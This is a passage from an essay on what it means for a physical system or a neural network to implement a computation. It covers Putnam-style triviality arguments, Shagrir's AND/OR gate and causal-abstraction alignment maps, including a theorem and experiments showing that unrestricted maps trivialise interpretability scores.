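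Choi argues that Putnam's relabelling can't create independent outputs. If the state of a wall at one moment determines its state at the next, the later output is predictable from the earlier one. So the wall has practically no independent outputs, and its intelligence density is close to zero.

As stated, this would count against computers as well. Choi proves in the same paper that when a system repeatedly applies a short fixed rule, each output is predictable from the one before. A multiplication program qualifies as knowing multiplication because its answers to unrelated problems are independent, even though the steps within one calculation are not. The relevant test for the wall is therefore whether its outputs for unrelated inputs are independent. Choi says they are not, but gives a reason that applies only to successive moments.

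The answer depends on what we count as an output. Different series of coins will give much the same result if we record only the temperature of Godfrey-Smith's bucket, but every series gives a different result if we record the ripples in full detail. Choi argues that a program's outputs are independent because they inherit the irregularity of its inputs. The same reasoning should apply to the ripples from long, unrelated series of coins. Choi holds that the domain determines the right level of description, but choosing a level means choosing a map from microstates to outputs, and Putnam's argument was about which maps we may choose. Choi admits that a truly random source also meets the independence condition. We could then exclude it only by whether its answers are correct, which depends on how we label them.

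A more basic problem is that Putnam's theorem concerns the inner states of automata that have no outputs. The device that prints only zeros and the prime tester each have one possible output, so log N is 0 and both have an intelligence density of zero, even though only one of them tests for primes. A rock could implement every automaton that has no inputs or outputs and still have no intelligence by this definition. Choi's condition may keep rocks from counting as intelligent, but it doesn't restrict the maps that make implementation trivial.

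We might try to extend the measure by counting labels as outputs and including the map in C. Suppose visitors scratch multiplication problems on a wall, and a map assigns the right product to each set of scratches. If the map is a list, C grows with every new product, and the density falls towards zero, as it should. If the map contains the 800-bit method, C stays fixed while the number of answers grows, so the wall and the map together count as knowing multiplication. But we could copy the problems onto paper, take the wall away, and get the same answers.

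## The function and meaning reply: use selects among the remaining maps

The causal and naturalness restrictions exclude the rock and the bucket, but they don't guarantee that a system implements only one model. Chalmers expects a brain, like a computer running two programs, to implement many automata, which describe different parts of the system or the same part at different levels of detail. Oron Shagrir has constructed a harder case, in which two equally detailed models describe the same parts at the same moment.

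Engineers rarely have this problem. *What does it mean for a system to compute?* (2025) points out that whoever builds a computer has a "computational blueprint", which specifies in advance how the machine's physical variables correspond to logical ones. We have no such blueprint for a brain. The same paper adds that we can view many systems as performing infinitely many computations, depending on how we decode their variables. If several of those decodings are lawful and natural, something other than our choice has to select one, or we have to accept them all.

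### One gate, two truth tables

Shagrir describes a logic gate with two inputs and one output, each a voltage between 0 and 10. It outputs more than 5 volts if both inputs are above 5, less than 2.5 if both are below 2.5, and between 2.5 and 5 otherwise. To read the voltages as digits, we choose a voltage that separates 0 from 1. If we call the three ranges low, medium and high, the inputs can combine in six ways, ignoring their order.

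| Inputs | Output | Line at 5 volts | Line at 2.5 volts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low, low | Low | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| Low, medium | Medium | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| Low, high | Medium | 0, 1 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| Medium, medium | Medium | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| Medium, high | Medium | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| High, high | High | 1, 1 → 1 | 1, 1 → 1 |

With the line at 5 volts, the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1, so the gate computes AND. With the line at 2.5 volts, the output is 0 only when both inputs are 0, so it computes OR.

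Both maps meet the requirements of the earlier replies. The strong conditionals hold because the gate responds in this way to any voltages it receives. The inputs and the output are on separate wires. Each digit stands for one continuous range of voltages, and a single number specifies each map.

The indeterminacy is limited, however. If we use both digits, we can assign 0 and 1 to the three ranges in six ways. The inputs and outputs need the same assignment, because in a circuit the output of one gate is the input of the next. Two of the six assignments fail because they give low and high the same digit. Two low inputs produce a low output, but a low and a high input produce a medium one, so the same pair of digits would have two different results. The other four give AND twice and OR twice. Two inputs allow sixteen truth tables, and no assignment gives the gate any of the other fourteen.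 Putnam's method, by contrast, lets us map a rock to any automaton we choose, provided the automaton has no inputs or outputs.

Two of the four successful assignments exchange the labels. For example, if high counts as 0 and everything else as 1, the map for AND becomes a map for OR. *On Two Different Kinds of Computational Indeterminacy* distinguishes this ambiguity about how we interpret the abstract states from the ambiguity about how we group physical states. Several philosophers think exchanging the labels only gives the same computation another name, although the exchange matters to an agent whose preferences depend on the labels. Their answer doesn't apply when we move the line between groups, because a voltage of 3 is then grouped with 7 instead of with 1.

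We can't count one copy of the gate as AND and the next as OR, since the line has to be in the same place throughout the circuit. Shagrir therefore adds a different gate, which outputs high if both inputs are high, low if at least one is low, and medium otherwise. This gate computes AND wherever we put the line. If it takes inputs A and B, and its output goes into the original gate together with C, the circuit computes "(A and B) and C" with the line at 5 volts and "(A and B) or C" with the line at 2.5. When A and B are at 7 volts and C is at 1 volt, the final output is medium, which correctly counts as 0 under the first formula and 1 under the second.

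Shagrir thinks that engineers could use such gates to build a system that implements two very complex automata with the same number of gates and the same amount of memory. He offers no proof and doesn't claim that ordinary systems do this. He also suggests that we could pair an automaton sufficient for a mind with any other of the same size, but gates with three ranges don't allow every such pairing. No such gate could compute OR with the line at 5 volts and AND with the line at 2.5, because for inputs of 7 volts and 1 volt its output would have to be both above 5 and below 2.5. With four ranges, a wire could carry two unrelated digits, but for at least one of them, two separated ranges would have to count as the same value, which makes the grouping less natural. Even so, a few suitable pairs are enough to challenge the thesis that the right computation suffices for a mind.

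### Accepting every lawful implementation

Chalmers accepts that one system may implement several automata. He grants that computational descriptions are relative to an observer in a "weak sense", since we can choose which of those automata to talk about. But we don't choose whether the system implements the one we mention. The gate responds as both an AND gate and an OR gate should before anyone chooses between the two descriptions, whereas Searle held that nothing computes until somebody interprets it.

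If a system implements two automata that are each sufficient for a mind, Chalmers expects there to be two minds. He suggests attributing mental properties to a system paired with an automaton, not to the system alone. He applies this to Searle's Chinese room, in which a person who knows no Chinese follows written instructions for manipulating Chinese symbols. The person's brain implements one automaton and the marks on the paper implement another, so the person's failure to understand Chinese doesn't rule out another mind in the room that does.

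The two automata in the room have separate causal structures, as two programs on one computer usually do, but the two in Shagrir's circuit consist of the same voltages. They are still different computations, because we can change a digit in one without changing it in the other. Lowering an input from 7 volts to 4 changes its digit for AND but not for OR, and lowering it from 4 to 1 changes its digit for OR but not for AND. Chalmers's independence condition doesn't exclude this overlap, since it concerns the components of a single automaton.

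Shagrir makes the consequence more striking by using only gates that compute the same function wherever we put the line. When both inputs of his other AND gate are at 3 volts, the output is also about 3 volts, which counts as 0, 0 → 0 with one line and 1, 1 → 1 with the other. A large system of such gates could implement the same automaton twice, in two different states. If experience depends on computational structure, the system could have one experience of a wholly red ball in front of it and another of a wholly blue one. These experiences would belong to two minds, neither of which need be aware of the other, so Shagrir doesn't call this a contradiction. He objects that the additional minds would be deluded about the world and would have no effects of their own, which makes it less plausible that computation is sufficient for a mind.

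Chalmers can accept these minds, strange as they are, and his account has the advantage of not depending on an observer. But it doesn't identify which computation explains what the system does. Suppose the gate's output goes to a motor that starts at 2.5 volts. We would explain the motor's behaviour by saying that the gate computes OR. The gate also implements AND, but that is irrelevant to this explanation.

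One way to reduce the number of computations a system implements is to count only the most detailed one. Scheutz proposed in 2001 that we first fix a physical theory, such as circuit theory, and then find the automaton that captures the system's whole causal structure in that theory's terms. For Shagrir's gate, that automaton is a three-valued gate. But Scheutz's definition still lets the system implement simpler automata that follow from the detailed one, so the gate still implements both AND and OR. We could add that only the most detailed automaton can give rise to a mind, but Shagrir calls this ad hoc. This requirement would mean that a person would lose their mind if some of their neurons turned out to have three stable states instead of two.

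A computer scientist can choose circuit theory as the physical theory because it suits the purpose of building and using computers. But a functionalist wants to explain purposes and meanings in terms of computation, so Shagrir thinks it would be circular to use purposes and meanings to decide which physical groupings count.

*The Determinacy of Computation* (Curtis-Trudel, 2022) takes a view close to Chalmers's. A system can implement several computations relative to different labelling schemes, but it has a unique computational identity relative to each scheme. Speed is relative in a similar way. A passenger walking along a train has one speed relative to the train and another relative to the ground, and neither is a matter of opinion. This is enough for a computational explanation that states its labelling scheme, but it leaves open whether anything about a brain favours one scheme over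 another.

### What the states represent

Shagrir's own answer is that meaning selects the computation. He defends this semantic view in *On Egan's Conception of Computation* with the example of a robot arm. Pressure sensors on the left and right of the arm's grasping surface feed a gate that operates at only two voltages, high and low. The gate outputs high if at least one input is high.

Suppose each sensor sends a high voltage when pressed. A high output then means there is pressure on the left, the right or both sides, so the gate computes OR. In another arm, each sensor sends a low voltage when pressed. The gate outputs low only when both inputs are low, so a low output means there is pressure on both sides, and the gate computes AND. The gates in the two arms are physically identical, but their voltages represent different things.

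Whether this selection is independent of an observer depends on what makes a voltage represent pressure. If the voltage represents pressure because pressure reliably causes it, the first arm computes OR even if nobody ever looks at the arm. The computation depends on an engineer if the voltage represents pressure only because the engineer reads it that way.

Shagrir raises a version of this problem for Frances Egan. In *Deflating Mental Representation* (2025), Egan treats the content of mental states as a "gloss" on a theory of the mind but holds that the computational structures are real. If content helps determine what a system computes, the computation is partly a gloss too. Egan sets aside deviant interpretations because they explain nothing, but interpreting the gate as OR explains the movement of one arm, and interpreting it as AND explains the movement of the other.

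The three-range gate shows how the ambiguity can return in the theory of content. If each sensor sends a medium voltage for a light touch and a high voltage for firm pressure, an output above 2.5 volts always goes with "a touch on at least one side", and an output above 5 volts always goes with "firm pressure on both sides". A theory on which signals represent whatever reliably causes them doesn't settle whether the threshold is 2.5 or 5 volts, because both correlations are reliable. The theory would need a further fact, such as how the rest of the arm uses the signal.

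The semantic view also creates a problem for anyone who wants to explain minds by computation. Chalmers leaves meaning out of his definition of implementation because he hopes the right computation will be enough for a mind and much of what goes with it. If a system's states must have meanings before it computes one thing rather than another, computation can't be the source of all meaning. This isn't a problem for Shagrir, who rejects the thesis that computation is sufficient for a mind.

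### What the system is for

The mechanistic account is meant to define computation without appealing to meaning. *Review of Physical Computation* quotes Gualtiero Piccinini's definition from a 2015 book, in which a computing system is a mechanism whose teleological function is to perform a physical computation. A mechanism consists of organised parts that do things, and its teleological function is what it is for, as a heart is for pumping blood. Physical computation means handling "medium-independent" variables according to a rule. The variables are medium-independent because the rule depends only on differences between their values, so water pressure could in principle replace voltage.

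Piccinini determines what a device computes by looking at how it interacts with its immediate surroundings. For a computer these may be the keyboard and display, and for a nervous system they may be the sensory receptors and muscle fibres. If a motor responds the same way to every output above 2.5 volts, medium and high outputs have the same effect, so the gate computes OR. If the motor needs 5 volts, the gate computes AND. No observer has to choose between the two functions or say what the voltages represent. This answer seems right whenever some later component responds the same way to medium outputs as it does to either low or high ones.

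Shagrir replies that we can extend the construction to the motor. Suppose that the arm makes a small movement when the output is medium and a large one when it is high. The system then computes OR if we count any movement as 1, and AND if we count only large movements, as before. We could avoid this by specifying the outputs physically, for example as the movement of a certain kind of metal arm, but then a robot with metal arms could never perform the same computation as a person, whose arms aren't metal.

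Shagrir adds that Piccinini's answer doesn't help the thesis that the right computation suffices for a mind. If the surroundings select the computation from outside, the automaton inside the system isn't sufficient for a mind by itself. If the surroundings are part of the automaton, the larger system can have the same ambiguity. Piccinini doesn't set out to defend the thesis, so this is an objection only to combining the thesis with his account.

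According to Shagrir, some philosophers who appeal to function have responded by citing facts about the environment. Consider a gripper whose fingers slow down when the gate's output is medium and stop when it is high. If somebody designed it to pick up eggs, the behaviour that matters is slowing down at the first touch on either side, so the gate's job is to compute OR. If somebody designed an identical gripper to lift bricks, the behaviour that matters is stopping once the fingers have a firm hold on both sides, so the gate's job is to compute AND. Each gripper's history determines which function its gate computes, whatever a later observer thinks, although for an artefact that history includes a designer's intentions. For an animal's nervous system, natural selection could determine the function instead.

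The function and meaning reply implies that two physically identical systems can compute different things, which is hard to accept for anyone who thinks that a system's present structure determines its mental life. It also doesn't always select a single computation. A gripper designed for both eggs and bricks has both functions, so we would have to say that it computes both OR and AND. Chalmers would have said this at the start, but the gripper's functions now give us a reason to mention these two computations.

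Shagrir, in *The Nature of Physical Computation*, raises a different worry about relying on the functions of parts. He describes a network that places n queens on an n × n chessboard so that no two share a row, column or diagonal. Each square has a cell, and each active cell suppresses the others in its row, column and diagonals. Every cell does the same kind of job, so a list of the cells and their connections doesn't explain why the network reaches a stable state, or why that state is a solution. To explain that, we need a quantity for the whole network, called its energy, which is lowest exactly when the queens are in allowed positions. A mechanist can say that the network as a whole is for solving the puzzle, but then the function of the whole selects among the maps, and the parts contribute less than the mechanist's account suggests.

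Some mechanists do not use teleological function. In *Individuation Without Representation*, Dewhurst tries to answer the gate examples without appealing to content, and others rely on Dewhurst for the view that physical properties alone distinguish computations. But in *Against computational perspectivalism*, Coelho Mollo reads both Dewhurst and Schweizer as holding that the nature of a computing system depends on observers' explanatory perspective. So a mechanistic account may still depend on observers.

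### Matching the information

In their 2024 book *The Physical Signature of Computation*, Neal Anderson and Piccinini try to make the selection depend on physical structure. Their *Introductory remarks on The Physical Signature of Computation* explains the central condition, physical-computational equivalence, which requires a physical state to carry the same information about the unfolding computation as the computational state it maps to, "neither more nor less". They say that this condition excludes the arbitrary groupings on which the triviality arguments and the indeterminacy of computation depend, and that computation is therefore objective and determinate.

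Kersten's (2026) review of Neal Anderson and Gualtiero Piccinini's *The Physical Signature of Computation* sets out three grades of description. A weak description needs only a map that fits the system's lawful behaviour. A robust description must also satisfy the equivalence condition, and a strong one further requires that an agent could use the system to compute. Anderson and Piccinini require a robust description for implementation. According to Kersten, a Chalmers-inspired argument that any system implements any finite-state automaton provides only a weak description, so they reject it.

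Chalmers's clock and dial show how such a construction can fail. In the earlier table, the state with the clock at 4 and the dial at 2 is labeled A. We can tell from this physical state that the automaton was just in E, whereas the label A alone leaves open whether it came from E or B. The physical state therefore carries more information about the computation than its label does, and a genuine implementation needn't keep such a record.

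Applied to Shagrir's gate, the condition seems to exclude both AND and OR. With the line at 5 volts, an output of 1 volt counts as 0. That voltage occurs only when both inputs are 0, but the digit 0 is compatible with three pairs of inputs. With the line at 2.5 volts, an output of 7 volts counts as 1. That voltage occurs only when both inputs are 1, but the digit 1 is also compatible with three pairs. Only the description with three values satisfies the condition, provided that the exact voltage within each range reveals nothing more about the inputs. The condition selects this description without reference to an observer or wider context. Requiring only that somebody could use the system would not select it, since an engineer could use the gate as either AND or OR.

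The result resembles the proposal that only the most detailed automaton counts, but Shagrir's objection about neurons with a third stable state is weaker against Anderson and Piccinini. They hold that cognition involves computation but that consciousness probably also requires physical qualities, so they don't claim that the choice of automaton alone determines a whole mind.

Ordinary computers pose a more pressing difficulty. The voltage that an AND gate produces for 0 may vary slightly with the inputs, so someone with a sensitive enough meter could tell what the inputs were. A strict reading of the condition would then imply that the gate doesn't compute AND. *Mapping robustly mechanisms out*, a commentary on the book, warns that leaving out "computationally irrelevant" states may upset the match in information, though it also suggests that referring to such states may clarify cases in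 which a system seems to perform several computations. A workable version of the condition has to let us ignore some physical differences. If it lets us ignore tiny variations in voltage but not the difference between 1 volt and 4, it needs a rule for which differences matter that doesn't already assume which computation the gate performs.

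## Unrestricted alignment maps between neural networks and algorithms

Researchers often use causal abstraction to define what it means for a neural network to implement an algorithm. This definition already includes much of what Putnam's critics asked for. The network must respond correctly to interventions, and in the strictest version each variable of the algorithm must have its own part of the network. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that a widely used looser version is trivial unless we restrict how the network's activations may be mapped to the algorithm's variables. If we may re-describe a layer's activations in any invertible way, then under fairly mild assumptions every network that solves a task implements every algorithm for that task.

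### A separate group of neurons for each variable

In this setting, an algorithm is a causal model without loops, with input variables, inner variables and an output. For example, an algorithm can compute the AND of two bits, p and q, by copying p into an inner variable V1 and q into another, V2, then outputting 1 if both are 1. A network is also a causal model, with its activations as the variables.

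To compare the two, we need an alignment. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) gives a definition that goes back to a 2019 paper by Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern. We sort the network's neurons into groups that don't overlap, one for each variable of the algorithm, and put any neurons that correspond to nothing in a leftover group. For each variable, we then choose a function that turns the activations in its group into a value of the variable. Together these functions make up a map τ from states of the network to states of the algorithm. The algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network if

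τ(N(x, i)) = A(τ(x), τ(i))

for every input x and every intervention i that has a counterpart in the algorithm. N(x, i) is the network's complete state when it receives x and somebody carries out i, and A gives the algorithm's state in the same way. As in the simple mapping account, two routes have to lead to the same place. We can intervene on the network and translate the result, or translate first and intervene on the algorithm.

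Separate groups of neurons do the work of Chalmers's independence condition, but they can hide a structure that is really there. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show this with a tiny network for AND. It has two hidden units,

h1 = 0.94p − 0.34q

h2 = 0.34p + 0.94q

and it outputs 1 if h1 + h2 is more than 1.8. The sum is 1.88 when both inputs are 1 and at most 1.28 otherwise, so the network always answers correctly.

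Suppose we think h1 corresponds to V1 and h2 to V2. We can test this with an interchange intervention, which takes a value from a run on one input (the source) and puts it into a run on another input (the base). Let the base input be (0, 1) and the source input be (1, 1). In the algorithm, swapping in the source's value changes V1 from 0 to 1, so the output should become 1. In the network, h1 changes to 0.60 while h2 stays at 0.94. Their sum is only 1.54, so the output is still 0 and the proposed alignment fails.

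But the two hidden units are the two inputs rotated by 20 degrees. Rotating them back gives new coordinates, y1 and y2, that equal p and q. If we swap y1 and rotate the result forwards again, the hidden units become 0.60 and 1.28. The output is then 1, which matches the algorithm's output, and the outputs also match for every other swap. The network therefore encodes p along a direction that runs across both neurons, not in either neuron alone.

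### Alignment maps and how researchers find them

An alignment map, written φ, is an invertible function that turns a layer's activations into the same number of new coordinates. Rotation is a simple case. An algorithm is a distributed abstraction of a network if, after some alignment map has re-described each layer, the new coordinates can be sorted into separate groups that meet the conditions above. An interchange intervention on a variable v now has four steps:

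1. Run the network on the base and the source as far as the chosen layer.
2. Apply φ to both sets of activations.
3. Replace the base's coordinates for v with the source's.
4. Apply the inverse of φ and run the rest of the network on the activations that result.

In the last step, the inverse of φ determines which activations the rest of the network receives, so a sufficiently flexible φ can affect what the network does after a swap. Putnam's map has no such effect on the rock, because it only labels the rock's states.

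Researchers cannot test every value a coordinate could take, so in practice they swap in only values that arise on some input, possibly after swaps of the same kind earlier in the network. Sutter and colleagues call these interventions input-restricted. If the coordinate for v is 0.3 on some inputs and 5 on all the others, researchers don't have to specify what the network should do when it is 4. The restriction applies to each swapped value separately, so a swap may still combine coordinate values that never occur together on any input.

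Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search to find a suitable φ. The researcher picks a layer and decides how many coordinates each variable gets. The search starts with some rotation, performs many swaps, and compares the network's outputs with those the algorithm predicts. Gradient descent, the method of repeated small corrections also used to train neural networks, then adjusts the rotation to reduce the errors. The network and the algorithm stay unchanged. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps after which the network gives the predicted output. Guessing would score about 50% on a yes-or-no task with balanced answers.

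The search uses only final outputs and, as Sutter and colleagues point out, mostly ignores the functions that are supposed to turn coordinates into values of the algorithm's variables. A high IIA shows that the coordinates for v affect the output as v should, but leaves some doubt about what they contain. Geiger, Wu and colleagues found a clear case of this in BERT, an early language model, after training it to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs by a single word. Their search reached an IIA of 100% for a variable that records whether the first word entails the second, as "taxi" entails "car". A further rotation then split the same coordinates almost perfectly into one part for each word. The coordinates held the two words, and the rest of the network could still compute the relation between them.

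### The theorem and its assumptions

Sutter and colleagues' Theorem 1 makes five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, meaning that we could put them all in a numbered list, even if the list never ends.
2. Every layer is input-injective, so two different inputs never produce the same activations.
3. From every layer, the network can reach every output. For each possible answer, some activations in that layer make the network prefer it strictly to all others.
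4. The network is wide and deep enough to give each variable of the algorithm its own neuron, in an order that respects the algorithm's, with at least one neuron to spare in every layer.
5. The network solves the task.

Given these assumptions, any algorithm for the task is an input-restricted distributed abstraction of the network.

The first assumption holds for texts and digital images. The second is less obvious, because a layer can destroy information, for example by replacing all negative numbers with 0. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, almost surely satisfy it before training. For two different inputs to produce the same activations, some randomly chosen weight would have to take one exact value from a continuous range, which has probability zero. There are only countably many pairs of inputs, so the probability that this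 happens for even one pair is also zero. In this proof, weights and activations are real numbers with unlimited precision.

The third assumption can fail in a language model with a large vocabulary, because some words may never be the most likely output. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that this rarely happens in practice. The fourth assumption excludes only networks that are too small for the algorithm.

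In a 2025 paper on computational explanation, Geiger and colleagues connect the theorem with the triviality arguments of Putnam and Searle. They note that many people had presumed that causal or counterfactual requirements would stop such arguments. They accept that if any translation is allowed, every neural network implements every algorithm under minimal conditions, both on their own analysis and plausibly on earlier causal ones.

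### An example with XOR

XOR outputs 1 if exactly one of two bits is 1. A network for XOR could have two units in its last hidden layer. The first is 1 if the inputs a and b differ and 0 if they match. The second is a copy of a. The network outputs 1 if the first unit is above one half, and the second unit does not affect the output.

The algorithm instead computes v = a AND b first, and then outputs (a OR b) AND NOT v. The network does not appear to run this algorithm, since no part of it seems to compute a AND b and pass the result on.

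We build an alignment map by numbering the four inputs from 1 to 4 and setting both new coordinates of each input's activations to that input's number.

| Input (a, b) | Activations | Output | New coordinates | v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 2, 2 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 1 | 3, 3 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 0 | 4, 4 | 1 |

The first coordinate stands for v, with 4 meaning 1 and any other number meaning 0. The second is the spare coordinate, which no swap changes.

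Now take (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source. Swapping v changes the coordinates from (2, 2) to (4, 2). In the algorithm, a is still 0 and b is still 1, but v is now 1, so the output should be 0. No input produces the coordinates (4, 2), so we can match them to any unused activations that make the network output 0, such as 0.2 and 0.5. The swap then has the predicted effect.

Two coordinates, each from 1 to 4, can be combined in sixteen ways. Four of these combinations are the inputs. Of the other twelve, five require an output of 0 and seven an output of 1. We assign each of the twelve its own unused activations, with the first unit below one half for the five and above one half for the seven. Every swap now gives the right result, so the IIA is 100%.

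The map needs the second unit even though the network never uses it. Without that unit, the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1) would produce the same activation, so no map could give v the value 0 for one and 1 for the other. With it, the same method works for other algorithms. For an algorithm that begins with a OR b, we would change the meaning of the first coordinate and choose new activations for the twelve combinations. In each case we have to work out the required output ourselves before we can choose the activations, so the algorithm is computed in our map and the network only outputs the result.

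### The general proof

For larger networks, the proof repeats this construction one layer at a time. Before any intervention on a given layer, that layer can have only countably many sets of activations, including those that result from swaps in earlier layers. The map gives these sets coordinates so that no two share a value in any coordinate, which is possible because each coordinate can be any of uncountably many real numbers.

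Each coordinate by itself now identifies the activations it came from. Since earlier layers lost no information, it also determines the correct values of all the algorithm's earlier variables, and therefore the value of whichever variable comes next. The spare coordinate preserves the same information through any swap, so later layers can still recover what happened before. This step requires layers to keep apart the activations that swaps create, which is slightly more than assuming that different inputs stay apart.

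The swaps produce only countably many new combinations of coordinates, and the algorithm requires a particular output for each one. By the third assumption, some activations make that output score strictly higher than every other. The network's calculations are continuous, so the output still scores highest after small changes to those activations, and a whole region of activations gives the required output. The region contains uncountably many points, and only countably many are already in use, so there is always an unused one for the next combination.

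So far, φ covers only countably many activations and equally many combinations. The remaining activations and combinations form uncountable sets of the same size, so any one-to-one pairing between them makes φ invertible. We then move on to the next layer.

The resulting map may be very irregular. Nearly identical activations can have unrelated coordinates, and somebody has to choose the destination of each new combination separately. Sutter and colleagues describe it as a form of extreme overfitting, which means fitting particular examples without capturing any general pattern. They stress that the theorem shows only that such a map exists, not that anyone could learn it from a limited number of examples.

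### The parallel with Chalmers

Sutter and colleagues cite neither Putnam nor Chalmers, but their proof closely resembles two of Chalmers's constructions. An input-injective layer has a different state for every input, so it serves as an input memory. Chalmers had to add such a memory to the device that prints only zeros before it could count as testing for primes, whereas a transformer has one from the start, according to the result about random weights.

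For combinatorial-state automata, a memory in each part wasn't enough, because each part's label had to be correct whatever its neighbours contained. The alignment map avoids this problem because each new coordinate can depend on every neuron in the layer, and the inverse map can handle each combination of coordinates separately. Chalmers's independence condition rules out such global maps. As with the clock hand that stood for three digits, a system that can carry out every swap doesn't necessarily have separate parts.

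The alignment map satisfies an independence condition, but only for coordinates that it defines. Requiring the condition to hold for the original neurons would block the theorem, but it would also exclude the small AND network, whose two variables become perfectly separate after a 20-degree rotation.

Chalmers also argued that a system that copies everything into every part would soon need more space for its records than the universe has. This argument doesn't apply to the theorem, because a single real number has infinitely many digits and can record anything. But computers store numbers with finite precision, and a 32-bit number has about 4.3 billion possible values, far too few to identify every text that a language model might receive. The theorem is therefore an idealisation for actual networks, and experiments are needed to show how closely a trained map can approach it.

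### Hierarchical equality

Geiger, Wu and colleagues originally tested their method on a task called hierarchical equality. Like the circuit of equality gates described earlier, the network must output "true" if two pairs are both equal or both unequal, but each of its four inputs is an object represented by a list of numbers. They compared a trained network with three algorithms. The first computes both equalities and then compares them. The second computes only the left equality as a separate step. The third copies the first object and does all the computation in the final step.

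The following figures are for a network with three layers of 16 neurons, using rotations and the largest number of coordinates per variable tried for this network. Each is the best of three runs, measured on the data used to find the rotation.

| Algorithm | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both equalities | 100% | 57% | 50% |
| Left equality | 90% | 56% | 50% |
| Copy of the first object | 52% | 53% | 51% |

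These results suggest that the network computes the two equalities in its first layer and has combined them by the third. They don't support the copying algorithm in any layer. A direct search for groups of neurons, without rotation, found only 60% alignment for both equalities in layer 1.

They also tried their method on networks with random weights, whose answers were no better than chance. Rotations raised IIA only when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16 numbers in the input, which gave the search a huge amount of random structure to choose from. They took this as a check that the method couldn't create new behaviour.

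Sutter and colleagues repeated the experiment with a more flexible alignment map, a reversible residual network (RevNet). A RevNet can serve as an alignment map because all its calculations can be undone, and adding layers or widening them makes it more powerful. With a ten-layer RevNet, the drop between the first and third layers disappeared, and both algorithms based on equality reached nearly perfect IIA in every layer of the trained network. Someone who used only this map would have no reason to think that the third layer differed from the first.

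The most powerful map also exceeded 80% for both equalities in a network with random weights and only 16 neurons per layer, in the best of five runs. Simpler maps did badly at first and gradually improved as the network learned the task.

IIA for the copying algorithm stayed near 50% whatever map they used. To see whether this contradicted the theorem, they checked whether the network had lost information about its inputs. In ten runs with 1.28 million random inputs each, they found no two inputs with the same activations. When they trained the map on only 1,000 examples, IIA on those examples exceeded 99%. With 1.28 million examples, IIA never exceeded 55%, even on the training data. Apparently, the RevNet could memorise a small number of examples but was too small for the complicated map that the proof describes.

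Their measurements of distance suggest why. In the third layer, the closest pairs of inputs that agreed on both equalities were about 45 times closer together than the closest pairs that disagreed on at least one. Among the original inputs, the ratio was only about two. Objects that play the same role in the puzzle still produce different activations in that layer, but the differences are tiny. A map that swaps the first object has to recover all four of its numbers from those differences, whereas a map that swaps an equality only has to recover which of two values it has.

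Strictly speaking, the theorem doesn't cover this task, because the inputs can be any real numbers between −0.5 and 0.5 and so aren't countable. A computer can represent only finitely many of these inputs, but it can also represent only finitely many activations. The failure of the copying algorithm is therefore compatible with the theorem, and it shows that a map of fixed size can still exclude some algorithms.

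Another experiment is more worrying for anyone who hopes to identify the right algorithm, because Sutter and colleagues knew which one their network was using. The task involves three equalities, P, Q and R, and the answer is (P AND Q) OR (Q AND R). By the distributive law, this is the same as Q AND (P OR R). The first algorithm computes (P AND Q) and (Q AND R) and then combines them, while the second combines Q and (P OR R). The researchers trained a network to store the first algorithm's inner variables in designated neurons of its second layer. In that layer, linear maps gave the first algorithm a perfect score and the second about 75%. With a RevNet, the difference almost vanished. When they trained a network to use the second algorithm instead, the first scored about 65% with linear maps and 100% with a RevNet.

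### Language models that cannot do the task

The second main experiment uses language models on a task called indirect object identification. The model reads a text such as "Ana and Ben found a coin. Ben gave it to" and has to continue with "Ana". The algorithm has one inner variable, which records the order of the names. If the order is Ana, Ben, Ana, the answer is the second name, and if it is Ana, Ben, Ben, the answer is the first. Replacing this variable's value with the value from a text with the opposite order should make the model choose the other person.

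Sutter and colleagues used four Pythia models with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Only the two larger models learned the task. They trained each alignment map on a million swaps and applied it to the model's middle layer, where half of the coordinates stood for the inner variable.

With a RevNet, Sutter and colleagues achieved perfect IIA on all four models before any training. The 31M and 70M models still aligned with the algorithm after full training, though less well than at the start. The researchers suggest that the activations of small models may become concentrated in a few directions late in training, which would make the information harder for the map to extract.

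They also measured IIA throughout the 410M model's training. The model began to get the task right only after about 3,000 steps, but a map with eight layers had nearly perfect IIA from the beginning, so its score did not show when the model learned the task. Maps with one or two layers reached perfect scores later in training. Linear maps came close to perfect scores only at the end, and their scores roughly followed the model's performance.

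The results mostly held when Sutter and colleagues repeated the test on five versions of the 410M model that differed in their random starting points. One version never learned the task. Another learned it, but they couldn't find a good alignment for it even with a RevNet, and they suspect that they hadn't tuned the training of the map well enough. For the smallest models, the search succeeded only with 64-bit numbers and a different learning rate, as we might expect if the map relies on very small differences between activations.

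The theorem assumes that the network solves the task, so it can't explain the perfect scores of untrained models. It needs this assumption because, without a swap, applying φ and then its inverse returns the original activations, and the network gives its usual answer. If that answer is wrong, no alignment map can correct it. So only the experiments support the claim that a network can align with an algorithm for a task it can't do.

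A network that fails the task can still have perfect IIA because IIA measures only the network's answers after a swap. A swap usually creates a new combination of coordinates, and φ can map that combination to activations that produce the required answer. An untrained Pythia model may therefore name the wrong person without a swap and the right person after every swap. φ is itself a neural network trained on a million examples, so it may have learned the task.

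The algorithm isn't a causal abstraction of such a model, because the definition also covers the case with no intervention, where the model and the algorithm give different outputs. These cases therefore show that IIA, as researchers usually measure it, can be perfect when the relation it is meant to measure is absent. They don't extend the theorem to networks that can't do the task. We could detect such cases by also checking the model's ordinary answers, but that wouldn't help with the networks trained on the distributive law, which answer correctly and still align with the wrong algorithm.

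The scores on the language task come from sentences that were not in the map's training data, so the map had not simply memorised whole sentences. However, the names in those sentences did appear in the training data, and an untrained model's perfect score depends on this overlap.

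## What restricted alignment maps achieve in neural networks

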